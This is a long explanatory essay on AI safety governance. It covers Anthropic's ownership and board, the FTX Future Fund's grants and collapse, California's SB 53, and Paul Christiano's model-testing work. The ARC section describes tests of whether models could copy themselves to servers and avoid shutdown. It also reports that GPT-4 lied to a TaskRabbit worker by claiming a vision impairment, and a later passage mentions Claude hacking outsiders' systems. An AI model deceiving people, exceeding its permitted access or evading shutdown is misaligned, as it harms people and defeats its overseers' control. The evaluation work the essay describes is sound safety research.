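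The board's safety and risk committee has the same problem. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Running a drug company has taught Narasimhan a good deal about regulated and dangerous products. But neither man is an AI researcher, so on technical questions they must rely on what Anthropic's staff tell them, much as Helen Toner and her colleagues did at OpenAI.

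The trust appointed Narasimhan on April 14, 2026, which gave its appointees a majority of four to three. Kreps resigned the next month, leaving three directors on each side, and by early October the trust had still not replaced him. Under the charter in force at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had a right to control the board, but its appointees held a majority for only a few weeks before Amodei regained the deciding vote. This happened while Anthropic was preparing the largest share sale in history.

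### The founders' share

With the share sale, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company that the seven co-founders own together. The share has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many shares Anthropic later sells to the public. Public investors, who hold Class A shares, have the remaining 49.9 percent.

The founders can therefore decide who fills the three board seats the trust does not control. They vote as a group, and if a majority can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. A founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can lose membership in the group. The founders' extra votes begin to expire once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to Ya Libnan.

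The trust formally still has more power over the board than the founders, since it elects four directors and they elect three. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees agree. Employees vote through a special class of shares, Class E, which count only on certain limited questions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses those shares.

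In 2023 critics worried that investors might dissolve the trust if it cost them money. Public investors can no longer outvote the founders, so the main threat to the trust's independence now comes from inside the company. Anthropic's managers and staff can together overrule the trust, which elects most of the directors who oversee them.

OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023 and could press for Altman's return only by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote, and the share sale will make many of them millionaires, though most can't sell the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Many joined because they care about safety, and they might well side with the trust in a dispute. But if the trust ever wanted to halt a profitable model, those same employees would stand to lose a lot of money.

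Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", that they have worked together for years, and that it protects them from investors who want faster profits. That is a fair argument against control by the stock market, but it does not justify letting the founders overrule the trustees. If the founders are reliable stewards, the trust will seldom oppose them. The trust is most valuable if they turn out to be wrong, which is when they would want to overrule it.

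### Relatives, suppliers and charities

The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements, such as having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, which receives notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee. She also chairs the board, which supervises her brother, the chief executive.

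Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, with 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock after the sale, and both also sell it computing power. Their shares carry no general vote, but Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts control when Anthropic can draw on their financing. Google can tie up to $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of rent on chips at 9 percent interest. A shareholder with such a contract can reward growth without a vote. No public evidence shows that a supplier has used its contract to press Anthropic on safety, but delaying a product may make a revenue target harder to reach.

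In the filing, Rijo also found two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by charities. The agreements prevent those charities from voting against management, even if the charities come to believe that the company is acting dangerously.

More shares may soon go to charity. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and Anthropic plans to put another 5 percent of its stock into a public benefit fund. But Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. Breaking it would embarrass the founders, so the pledge has some force as what Toner and her co-authors called a costly signal.

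The $112 billion figure implies that the founders hold about $140 billion in total, or $20 billion each on average, and would still have $4 billion each after keeping the pledge. Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's safety policies, shares in one of these fortunes through his marriage. These sums make it much harder to treat the founders, or Karnofsky, as disinterested judges of how fast the company should go.

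### The "race to the top"

Amodei justifies building frontier AI with an argument he calls the "race to the top". A company that shows how to develop the technology responsibly raises the standard people expect of the whole industry. He says this works far better if the company is itself at the frontier, presumably because customers, rivals and governments pay less attention to a lab that has fallen behind. The argument resembles Open Philanthropy's view in 2016 that safety researchers belonged at top AI labs.

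Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is the best early evidence that the company influenced its competitors. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause if it could not. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. They might have done so anyway, because governments were also asking for such plans, but Anthropic had given them a model to copy.

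In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. This is hard to reconcile with the race to the top, which relies on a leading company's strict rules to put pressure on its rivals. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A promise to pause alone could let a less careful company take the lead, but Anthropic knew this when it made the promise.

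Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, included the change among nine criticisms he made in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces them with Amodei's reply. Four concern speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on faster AI research, and Claude now leading 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call that autumn for the industry to slow down. That answer is weak, because a company can reconsider its plans after its chief executive decides that everyone is moving too fast.

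Calvin also criticized how Anthropic dealt with the government. After Claude hacked outsiders' systems, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that claim. Anthropic had also circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled these matters better.

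He replied with his own list of decisions that had hurt the company. When regulation was unpopular, Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It put strict filters on its models to stop them from helping with biological weapons. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and refused to sell to companies based in China. It also clashed with the Defense Department. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions hurt Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

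Amodei's list is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. It is weaker evidence for the race to the top, which is a claim about how other companies respond. SB 53 is the best evidence on the list for that claim, because it also binds Anthropic's competitors. The draft bill weakens this evidence, because it would have overridden much of the state law that Anthropic takes credit for supporting. The bill contained some useful provisions, but Mowshowitz doubted that passing it would have been better than passing nothing.

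The argument is also hard to test. Calvin's list includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Anyone who accepts this can defend almost any step that keeps Anthropic ahead, including steps that speed up the race. Amodei has not said publicly how much acceleration would be too much, or what evidence would convince him that the strategy had failed.

Anthropic has at least begun to assess its own success publicly. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers five goals, including that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law". Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The trustees contribute a closing commentary, but Anthropic chose the goals and graded itself. Outside checks are more credible. METR, the testing group that grew out of Christiano's organization, questioned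 the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the current risk was low.

As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing, the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would take the other steps in Amodei's proposal for slowing down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. Its business plan therefore depends on a process that Amodei has warned needs careful pacing.

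Anthropic could pause for several months, releasing no new models, and still pay its suppliers. It had about $131 billion before the share sale, which added roughly $117 billion, and its contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. But its total commitments come to around $900 billion over a much longer period, and it can meet those only if its revenue keeps growing quickly.

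## Nick Beckstead, the FTX Future Fund and AI legislation

Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX supplied most of Anthropic's early capital, promised to give away his fortune. In November 2021, Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Foundation. Beckstead's Future Fund awarded $160 million in about six months and then collapsed along with FTX. Beckstead later co-founded the Secure AI Project, which helped pass a California law on the most advanced AI models.

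Beckstead helped build effective altruism before he worked for any grantmaker. In a comment on *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (Rose and lincolnq, 2023), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recalled that Beckstead was a member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, when it launched in 2009. Beckstead soon started a chapter at Rutgers University, where he earned his doctorate. He, Ord and Will MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, were the founding trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). According to his career summary, *About Me* (2025), he managed grants and research at Open Philanthropy in several areas, including machine learning for AI safety.

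### How the Future Fund gave money away

Beckstead launched the fund with MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan on February 28, 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022), they said they planned to give at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. Avital Balwit joined the team by the summer. None of them specialized in AI or any other single area of grantmaking.

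Five people could not investigate hundreds of grants the way Open Philanthropy did, so they tried to get others to find and judge projects. They began with an open call that gave applicants three weeks to propose projects. More than 1,700 applied, and the fund accepted 4 percent.

They also tried "regranting", in which a funder gives outsiders a budget to distribute on their own judgment. The Future Fund invited 21 regrantors at first and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. When a regrantor recommended a project, the staff checked it for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. They did not repeat the regrantor's assessment, and they usually approved the grant within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved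 the grant within a day, in time for him to turn down a job at a law firm.

Open Philanthropy had let its program officers award about a tenth of their grant money at their own discretion. The Future Fund set aside more than $100 million for people outside its staff to award with similar discretion.

The staff also chose some grants and investments themselves, including most of the largest. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) gives the totals after four months, which are rounded and so don't add up exactly:

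| Who chose the projects | Grants and investments | Total | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Staff, from their own search | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

AI received about 15 percent of the money, less than effective altruism itself, which received $34 million. Regrantors gave about a third of their money to AI, while the staff gave it only 7 percent of their own grant money, even though Beckstead had spent years on AI at Open Philanthropy. He may have thought Open Philanthropy would pay for the most obvious AI projects anyway.

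Most of the AI grants the team described were for technical research or training. The largest regrant, $5 million, went to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant whose reasoning people could supervise step by step. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work with students and collaborators on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. Only one AI grant the team described was mainly about government. It gave the Federation of American Scientists $1 million for work on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers.

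Kahn (2022) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund had awarded $160 million in total by September 1. If AI's share had stayed the same, AI would have received about $24 million, more than three times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI risk by October 2016.

### Whether it was a second opinion

A second large donor could have made AI safety groups less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, since a researcher whom Open Philanthropy had rejected could have applied elsewhere. But applying elsewhere would have helped only if the two funders sometimes disagreed about what was worth funding.

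Beckstead did not expect the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy to disagree much. When a reader asked what the fund would add, he replied that its work was "highly continuous with Open Phil's work" and that the two had very similar worldviews. He hoped that regranting and the open call would start projects that would not otherwise exist. The fund copied Open Philanthropy's 10 percent limit on universities' overhead costs. In the June update, the team thanked colleagues at Open Philanthropy, among others, for help they had relied on "extensively". The staff's own grants made up 55 percent of the money. The team had expected that the best of these would mostly have found funding anyway, and their experience was consistent with this.

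Regranting did more to widen the range of recipients. The team thought it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors funded. But it had looked for regrantors who shared its values, and it estimated that it would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, on its own judgment. This suggests that regrantors were better at finding unfamiliar people than at challenging the fund's ideas. Their pay also depended partly on whether the fund later supported the same projects, which rewarded them for guessing what Beckstead's team would like.

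The open call was the fund's best chance to attract people from outside the movement, and it disappointed the team. They had hoped technology founders would propose new projects, but most of the interesting applications came from effective altruists or people already working on these problems. A commenter objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement to develop a serious proposal. That criticism is fair, and it makes the call a poor test of whether outsiders would apply.

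The Future Fund was therefore a second source of money, but it did not provide an independent judgment about how to spend most of that money. It differed usefully from Open Philanthropy in its speed and its willingness to make very small grants. Nearly half of its grants were below $50,000, and many of these helped students and people changing careers. Regranting was a promising way to reach them, but the fund collapsed soon after its six-month trial of regranting was due to end, before anyone could tell how well most of the projects had worked.

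### Grants to the team's own organizations

Some of the largest grants went to groups that Beckstead and MacAskill helped to run or advise. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) counts about $33 million for organizations connected to MacAskill, or roughly a fifth of everything the fund awarded:

| Recipient | Amount | Ties to the fund's team |
|---|---|---|
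| Longview Philanthropy | $17.9 million | Beckstead and MacAskill were advisers |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $13.9 million | Beckstead and MacAskill were trustees of its parent charity |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | $1.2 million | MacAskill chaired its advisory board |

CEA and Longview were natural choices for a fund with these aims. CEA ran the movement's conferences and supported its student groups, and Longview was an experienced grantmaker. But Beckstead and MacAskill had responsibilities to both the fund and the organizations receiving its money. Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, gave $15 million to Longview while advising it. Longview used most of the money to make its own grants, which the fund's team described as another experiment in regranting.

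In the June update, the team said it checked regrantors' recommendations for conflicts of interest, but did not explain how it handled its own conflicts. Outsiders could not check the regrantors either, because the fund kept their names private. Several commenters defended the secrecy, saying that applicants would otherwise have flattered the regrantors or designed projects to please them. One of them acknowledged that secrecy could hide nepotism, but thought the open call had balanced that risk by letting anyone apply. But by then the fund had closed the call and had no plans to run another soon.

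### The collapse

In early November 2022, FTX could not repay its customers. The Future Fund's five staff members resigned in an open letter on November 10, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. They had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that funded their grants, and they expected the fund to break many of its promises. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologized to grantees and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

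Grantees who were still waiting for their money had to find it elsewhere or stop work. Those who had already received it faced the risk of having to give it back. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate can try to recover money that the company gave away earlier, so that creditors receive more. A charity may have to repay a grant it accepted in good faith and has already spent. The American Bankruptcy Institute summarized a Reuters report on university researchers, some left without promised funds and others trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. Topos Institute's *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) announced within days that the mathematical research group had declined its grant.

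Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the collapse still changed its grantmaking. Karnofsky announced that it would pause most new commitments for AI, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement for about a month. Many more projects would be competing for Moskovitz and Tuna's money, so he expected to reject a larger share of them. Groups that had never taken money from FTX could therefore lose funding too.

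Some readers argued that Open Philanthropy should spend more for a year or so instead. One reasoned that each extra dollar would do an unusual amount of good because the people, ideas and vetting were already in place, and suggested asking Beckstead's old team which grants it was most enthusiastic about and funding those. Another replied that FTX's support did not prove that a project was good, and preferred to offer three months' money so that people could find other work. Funding the old team's favorites would have saved time, but it would have meant trusting the Future Fund's judgment again before anyone had checked the results.

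Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees in its focus areas to apply for funding, including those who wanted to set aside their FTX money to return to creditors. It judged them by the same standard as other applicants, though it gave some weight to avoiding disruption. One reader asked it to guarantee grantees against repayment claims. Another warned that a guarantee could encourage the FTX estate to sue, just as an injured person is more likely to sue someone with insurance than a penniless student. Open Philanthropy did not plan to offer a guarantee.

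Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. It recorded its support for stranded organizations separately, so this figure understates how much it gave.

### Effective Ventures after FTX

The estate's largest known recovery from an effective altruist group came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that were the legal home of CEA, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and several other projects. Beckstead was a trustee of both charities and MacAskill of the British one. The charities announced in *EV updates*, from December 2023, that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

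Beckstead had recused himself from all board business about the collapse since November 2022, but FTX affected so many other decisions that he could contribute little as a trustee. He left both boards on August 23, 2023. *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* (lincolnq, 2023) reported MacAskill's departure a month later.

One critic asked why Beckstead had taken nine months to leave when the charities most needed active trustees. The boards had trouble finding replacements. MacAskill had meant to stay until new trustees arrived, but that took longer than expected. Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* explained that two other British trustees had also delayed leaving for about a year. One was Tasha McCauley, who was on OpenAI's board for most of that time. The shortage explains the delay, but it also shows how much the charities relied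 on a few people. As with Karnofsky at OpenAI, recusal could not solve a conflict that affected so much of the board's business, and Beckstead and the other trustees should have recognized that sooner.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the charity in December 2022 and published its findings in *Charity Inquiry* (2024). It found that two trustees' connections to FTX made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. Judging by the positions the report describes, these trustees were Beckstead and MacAskill. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and it gave no formal training on handling them. It also failed to follow its own financial policies as its income grew.

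The inquiry found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It concluded that the trustees without ties to FTX had responded quickly and protected the charity's assets. The Charity Commission's head of investigations said the charity was "on a surer footing for the future".

These findings clear the trustees of wrongdoing but not of carelessness, because the charity had no formal way to identify the most important conflict. The inquiry covered only the British charity, which returned about $4.2 million of the settlement. The American charity paid the remaining $22.5 million or so, which was 84 percent of the total.

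Effective Ventures decided to split up so that each project would have its own board. 80,000 Hours completed its separation in May 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). CEA had still not left when it published its report on 2025, *Building sustainable momentum*.

### What Beckstead knew and what he could have asked

There is no public evidence that Beckstead knew about the fraud. The law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures hired to investigate, held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no sign that any of the charities' staff, project leaders or trustees had known about the crimes. Effective Ventures published only this conclusion, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot see what the investigators learned about earlier warnings.

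Those warnings are the strongest part of the case against him. In 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, started Alameda Research, a trading firm, to make money for effective altruist causes. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other managers asked Bankman-Fried to step down. In a document seen by TIME, they accused him of misreporting numbers, dismissing calls for better accounting and lying "for his own gain". When he refused to leave, all four resigned, as did about half of the firm's 30 employees.

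Four people told TIME that around this time Mac Aulay and others warned Beckstead, MacAskill and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried. They said Mac Aulay was concerned about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his taking sole ownership of the firm after promising otherwise, and his relationships with subordinates. Most of TIME's sources were anonymous, but the magazine also reviewed emails and other documents from the period. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* also reported that people in the movement were arguing about his conduct that year.

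Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions during the Mintz investigation. MacAskill later discussed FTX in podcasts and in a post, *Personal reflections on FTX*, but Beckstead appears not to have given a comparable account. The public therefore doesn't know how seriously he took the warnings, or whether he asked Bankman-Fried about them before accepting the job.

He had some reasons to discount the warnings. Nobody warned him about a specific crime, and the early employees told TIME they had not foreseen a fraud on this scale. Most of the warnings came before Bankman-Fried started FTX in 2019. Some leaders of the movement distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics at CEA. By 2021 FTX had attracted large professional investors, who had better access to its accounts than a charity would and still missed the fraud.

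But Beckstead had reason to worry about the money even if he didn't suspect fraud. Several former managers had said that Bankman-Fried kept poor records and misled his colleagues, and both complaints bear directly on whether a donor will keep his promises. *How could we have avoided this* listed other signs that people in the movement could have seen before the collapse. Half of Alameda's staff had left at once, and Bankman-Fried held so much of the movement's wealth that his ruin would be a disaster for it.

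Beckstead could have asked how much cash the foundation itself held, or insisted that Bankman-Fried put the money for a year's grants into a separate account before the fund announced them. This would have reduced the number of unpaid grants, but it would not have protected grantees from repayment claims, because the money might still have belonged to FTX's customers. He could also have told applicants that the fund depended on one young company in a volatile business.

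Other people did ask questions. Our World in Data, a research publisher, turned down a $7.5 million offer from the fund after its trustees did due diligence. Its founder, Max Roser, did not say what they had found. In comments on the Future Fund's launch post, university administrators asked for basic facts about the foundation, such as its full name and charitable status. The University of California, Irvine, could not confirm that the foundation was a registered American charity. These were routine questions, not predictions of fraud, but a foundation that planned to give away $100 million in a year should have had the answers ready.

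Beckstead therefore failed to investigate his donor with the care he had given to grant recipients during seven years at Open Philanthropy. Applicants who knew his earlier work had good reason to assume he had checked where the money came from.

### The Secure AI Project and SB 53

After the collapse, Beckstead consulted on AI safety and governance, then became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The center's political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. By February 2025, Beckstead was leading the new Secure AI Project, which he had founded with Thomas Woodside.

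The group's main achievement is SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. In California, a bill's outside sponsors help develop and promote it, and a legislator introduces it. The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, according to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis. State senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, was the bill's author. The July version required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protected employees who report dangers. It also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster for AI research.

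The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. A later California Assembly analysis lists the main changes:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Some types of safety incident | Counted without actual harm | Count only if they cause harm |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Allowed if reasonable and made in good faith |
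| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside a company | Published | Confidential summaries to the state's emergency office |

The lower penalty matters little to the largest companies. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would earn $1 million in about eight minutes, so even a $10 million fine would not have worried it much. The law relies mainly on disclosure, which lets regulators, journalists and rivals compare what a company does with what it promised. The other changes are more damaging because they reduce what people can learn. If some incidents count only once someone has been harmed, a company can leave a near miss unreported, even though near misses are often the best warning of a later accident.

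The sponsors were still probably right to accept these changes. Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill a year earlier, and a modest law gave the state its first reliable information about how AI companies manage catastrophic risks. Beckstead's share of the credit is hard to judge, since the bill had an experienced author and two other sponsors, both of which had worked on SB 1047. The Intelligence Horizon's *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*, a 2026 podcast, describes Woodside as one of the law's lead advocates.

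Opinion in this circle had changed a lot by the time of SB 53. In 2016 Karnofsky, then Beckstead's boss, thought that regulating AI would probably do more harm than good. Nine years later Beckstead was sponsoring the bill, and Karnofsky's new employer, Anthropic, was supporting it. Models had become much more capable by then, so both men could reasonably have changed their minds.

By 2026 the Secure AI Project wanted stronger rules. In the Tom Steyer campaign's *Secure AI Project endorses Tom Steyer for governor*, Beckstead praised Steyer, a Democrat, as the only candidate with a detailed AI plan. He highlighted Steyer's commitments to mandatory safety testing before a model goes on sale and to minimum safety standards. Both would fill a large gap in SB 53, which requires a company to publish and follow a safety plan but doesn't let the state reject a plan for being too weak.

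## Paul Christiano from independent testing to government and OpenAI's board

The mandatory safety tests that Beckstead now wants depend on reliable ways to measure what a model can do, and Paul Christiano helped start that work. Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four early technical advisers, founded the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities before their release. He later tested models for the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the charity that controls OpenAI.

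From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He is best known for his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a 2017 experiment, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. The researchers trained a second model to predict the answers and used its predictions to reward the robot. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for one. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Critics say this sped up the whole industry, while Christiano has argued that the effect was modest and that alignment research needed the method as a starting point.

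### The first tests of GPT-4 and Claude

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which at first did only theoretical work. In its best-known problem, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may know what happened, but a person watching the video will not. ARC wanted a way to train the AI to report what it knows, even though the people training it would reward an answer that only looks right.

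In 2022 ARC added a team under Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, to test real models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team access to GPT-4 and Claude before releasing them in March 2023. The team tested whether a model could keep running without its developer by earning money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown. A model that could do this would be hard to stop if it escaped its developer's control.

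Language models only produce text, so ARC wrote a simple program that let them run code, reason in writing before each step, and hand tasks to copies of themselves. The researchers then tested the models on parts of the larger task, such as setting up a language model on a new server, writing a phishing message for a particular person, and hiring someone online. ARC concluded that neither model could carry out the whole task, though both completed many of the smaller steps.

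The most famous test was good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone to finish a task, but weak evidence that it could act alone. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and hired a worker through the site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal the truth, then replied that it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 came up with the lie, but a researcher carried out its instructions in the web browser because ARC had no tool that would let the model do so.

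The companies also limited what ARC could test. OpenAI provided several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let ARC fine-tune them (train them further on examples of the task). Someone who stole a model could fine-tune it, so tests without fine-tuning may underestimate the danger. ARC also never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI disclosed both limits in its system card.

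ARC published a fuller study in August 2023, testing four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that this did not rule out slightly better models succeeding. By then the testing team's work had little in common with ARC's theoretical research. ARC announced in September 2023 that the team would become a separate nonprofit. It took the name METR that December, with Barnes in charge, while Christiano stayed at ARC.

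### The tester's ties to the labs and the funder

When ARC tested the two models, Christiano had personal or professional ties to everyone involved:

| Organization | Part in the tests | Christiano's tie |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Tester | Founder and head |
| OpenAI | Developer of GPT-4 | Led alignment research there until 2021 |
| Anthropic | Developer of Claude | Former colleague of its chief executive; became a trustee in 2023 |
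| Open Philanthropy | Funder of ARC | Former technical adviser; married to Ajeya Cotra, who worked there on AI |

He had also lived with Dario Amodei in the mid-2010s, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

These ties could have biased the tests in either direction. A tester may go easy on friends, especially if those friends can refuse access next time. But ARC's researchers and funders believed that AI might become catastrophic, and alarming results would have made their work seem more important. ARC reported that both models fell short, which is evidence against exaggeration. It also described the researcher's part in the CAPTCHA test, so readers could discount the result. The greater weakness was that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have to let anyone test their models, so ARC could examine only what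 they offered.

Christiano's marriage to Cotra was a harder conflict of interest to manage, because she came to lead Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, the field in which he ran a research group. Open Philanthropy had generally stopped disclosing such relationships, so outsiders could not see who approved its grants to ARC or whether Cotra had recused herself.

Even if she always recused herself from ARC's grants, that would have covered only part of the conflict. A program officer also decides whether to fund other research groups, which competed with ARC for staff and attention. Someone who discusses alignment with Christiano at home may also come to find his approach more promising without intending to favor him. Open Philanthropy could not have removed that influence without giving the job to someone else, but it could have named the person who decided on ARC's grants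 and had an outside researcher review some of the other grants.

After FTX collapsed, ARC said it would return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. METR later reduced its dependence on the companies it tests by taking no payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

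### The appointment to the US AI Safety Institute

President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department new duties on AI, and the department set up the US AI Safety Institute to help carry them out. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety; Elizabeth Kelly was its director. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists his duties as designing and running tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and advising on ways to reduce the risks.

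Before Raimondo announced the appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed the hiring and kept it from the staff.

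The article relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", and it is unclear whether any of them worked at NIST. No resignations over the appointment appear to have become public. The article is therefore reasonable evidence that some people objected, but weak evidence of a wider revolt.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, which had received a Future Fund grant for AI policy, partly defended Christiano's appointment in comments to VentureBeat. The executive order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that. He also welcomed quick hiring because the order set tight deadlines. But he understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks, and said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's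 best people.

In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had made a similar complaint, criticizing NIST for planning research grants connected with the new institute without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, had been an Anthropic trustee alongside Christiano until that month. A scientist at NIST could reasonably have wondered whether the same circle of people was supplying the institute's ideas, contractors and senior staff.

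Critics could have made a stronger objection to Christiano's connections than the one they made to his philosophy. NIST can check whether a test measures what it is supposed to, whatever its designer believes, but it is harder to check whether he is too lenient with former colleagues. Christiano had worked for OpenAI and was a trustee of Anthropic, the two main companies he would test. He resigned from Anthropic's trust before starting, which removed the clearest conflict, and the Commerce Department publicly described his work at OpenAI.

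### From safety institute to CAISI

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so the institute depended on the companies' cooperation, as ARC had. But it could draw on government experts in weapons and intelligence whom a small nonprofit could not hire.

The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The American testers tried o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45 percent, while the best of the other models they tried solved 35 percent. Officials can use such comparisons to see how fast a dangerous skill is improving, but not to determine the score at which a company should hold a model back. The institutes published both reports after the models were on sale, so the public could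 not use them to judge whether the releases were wise.

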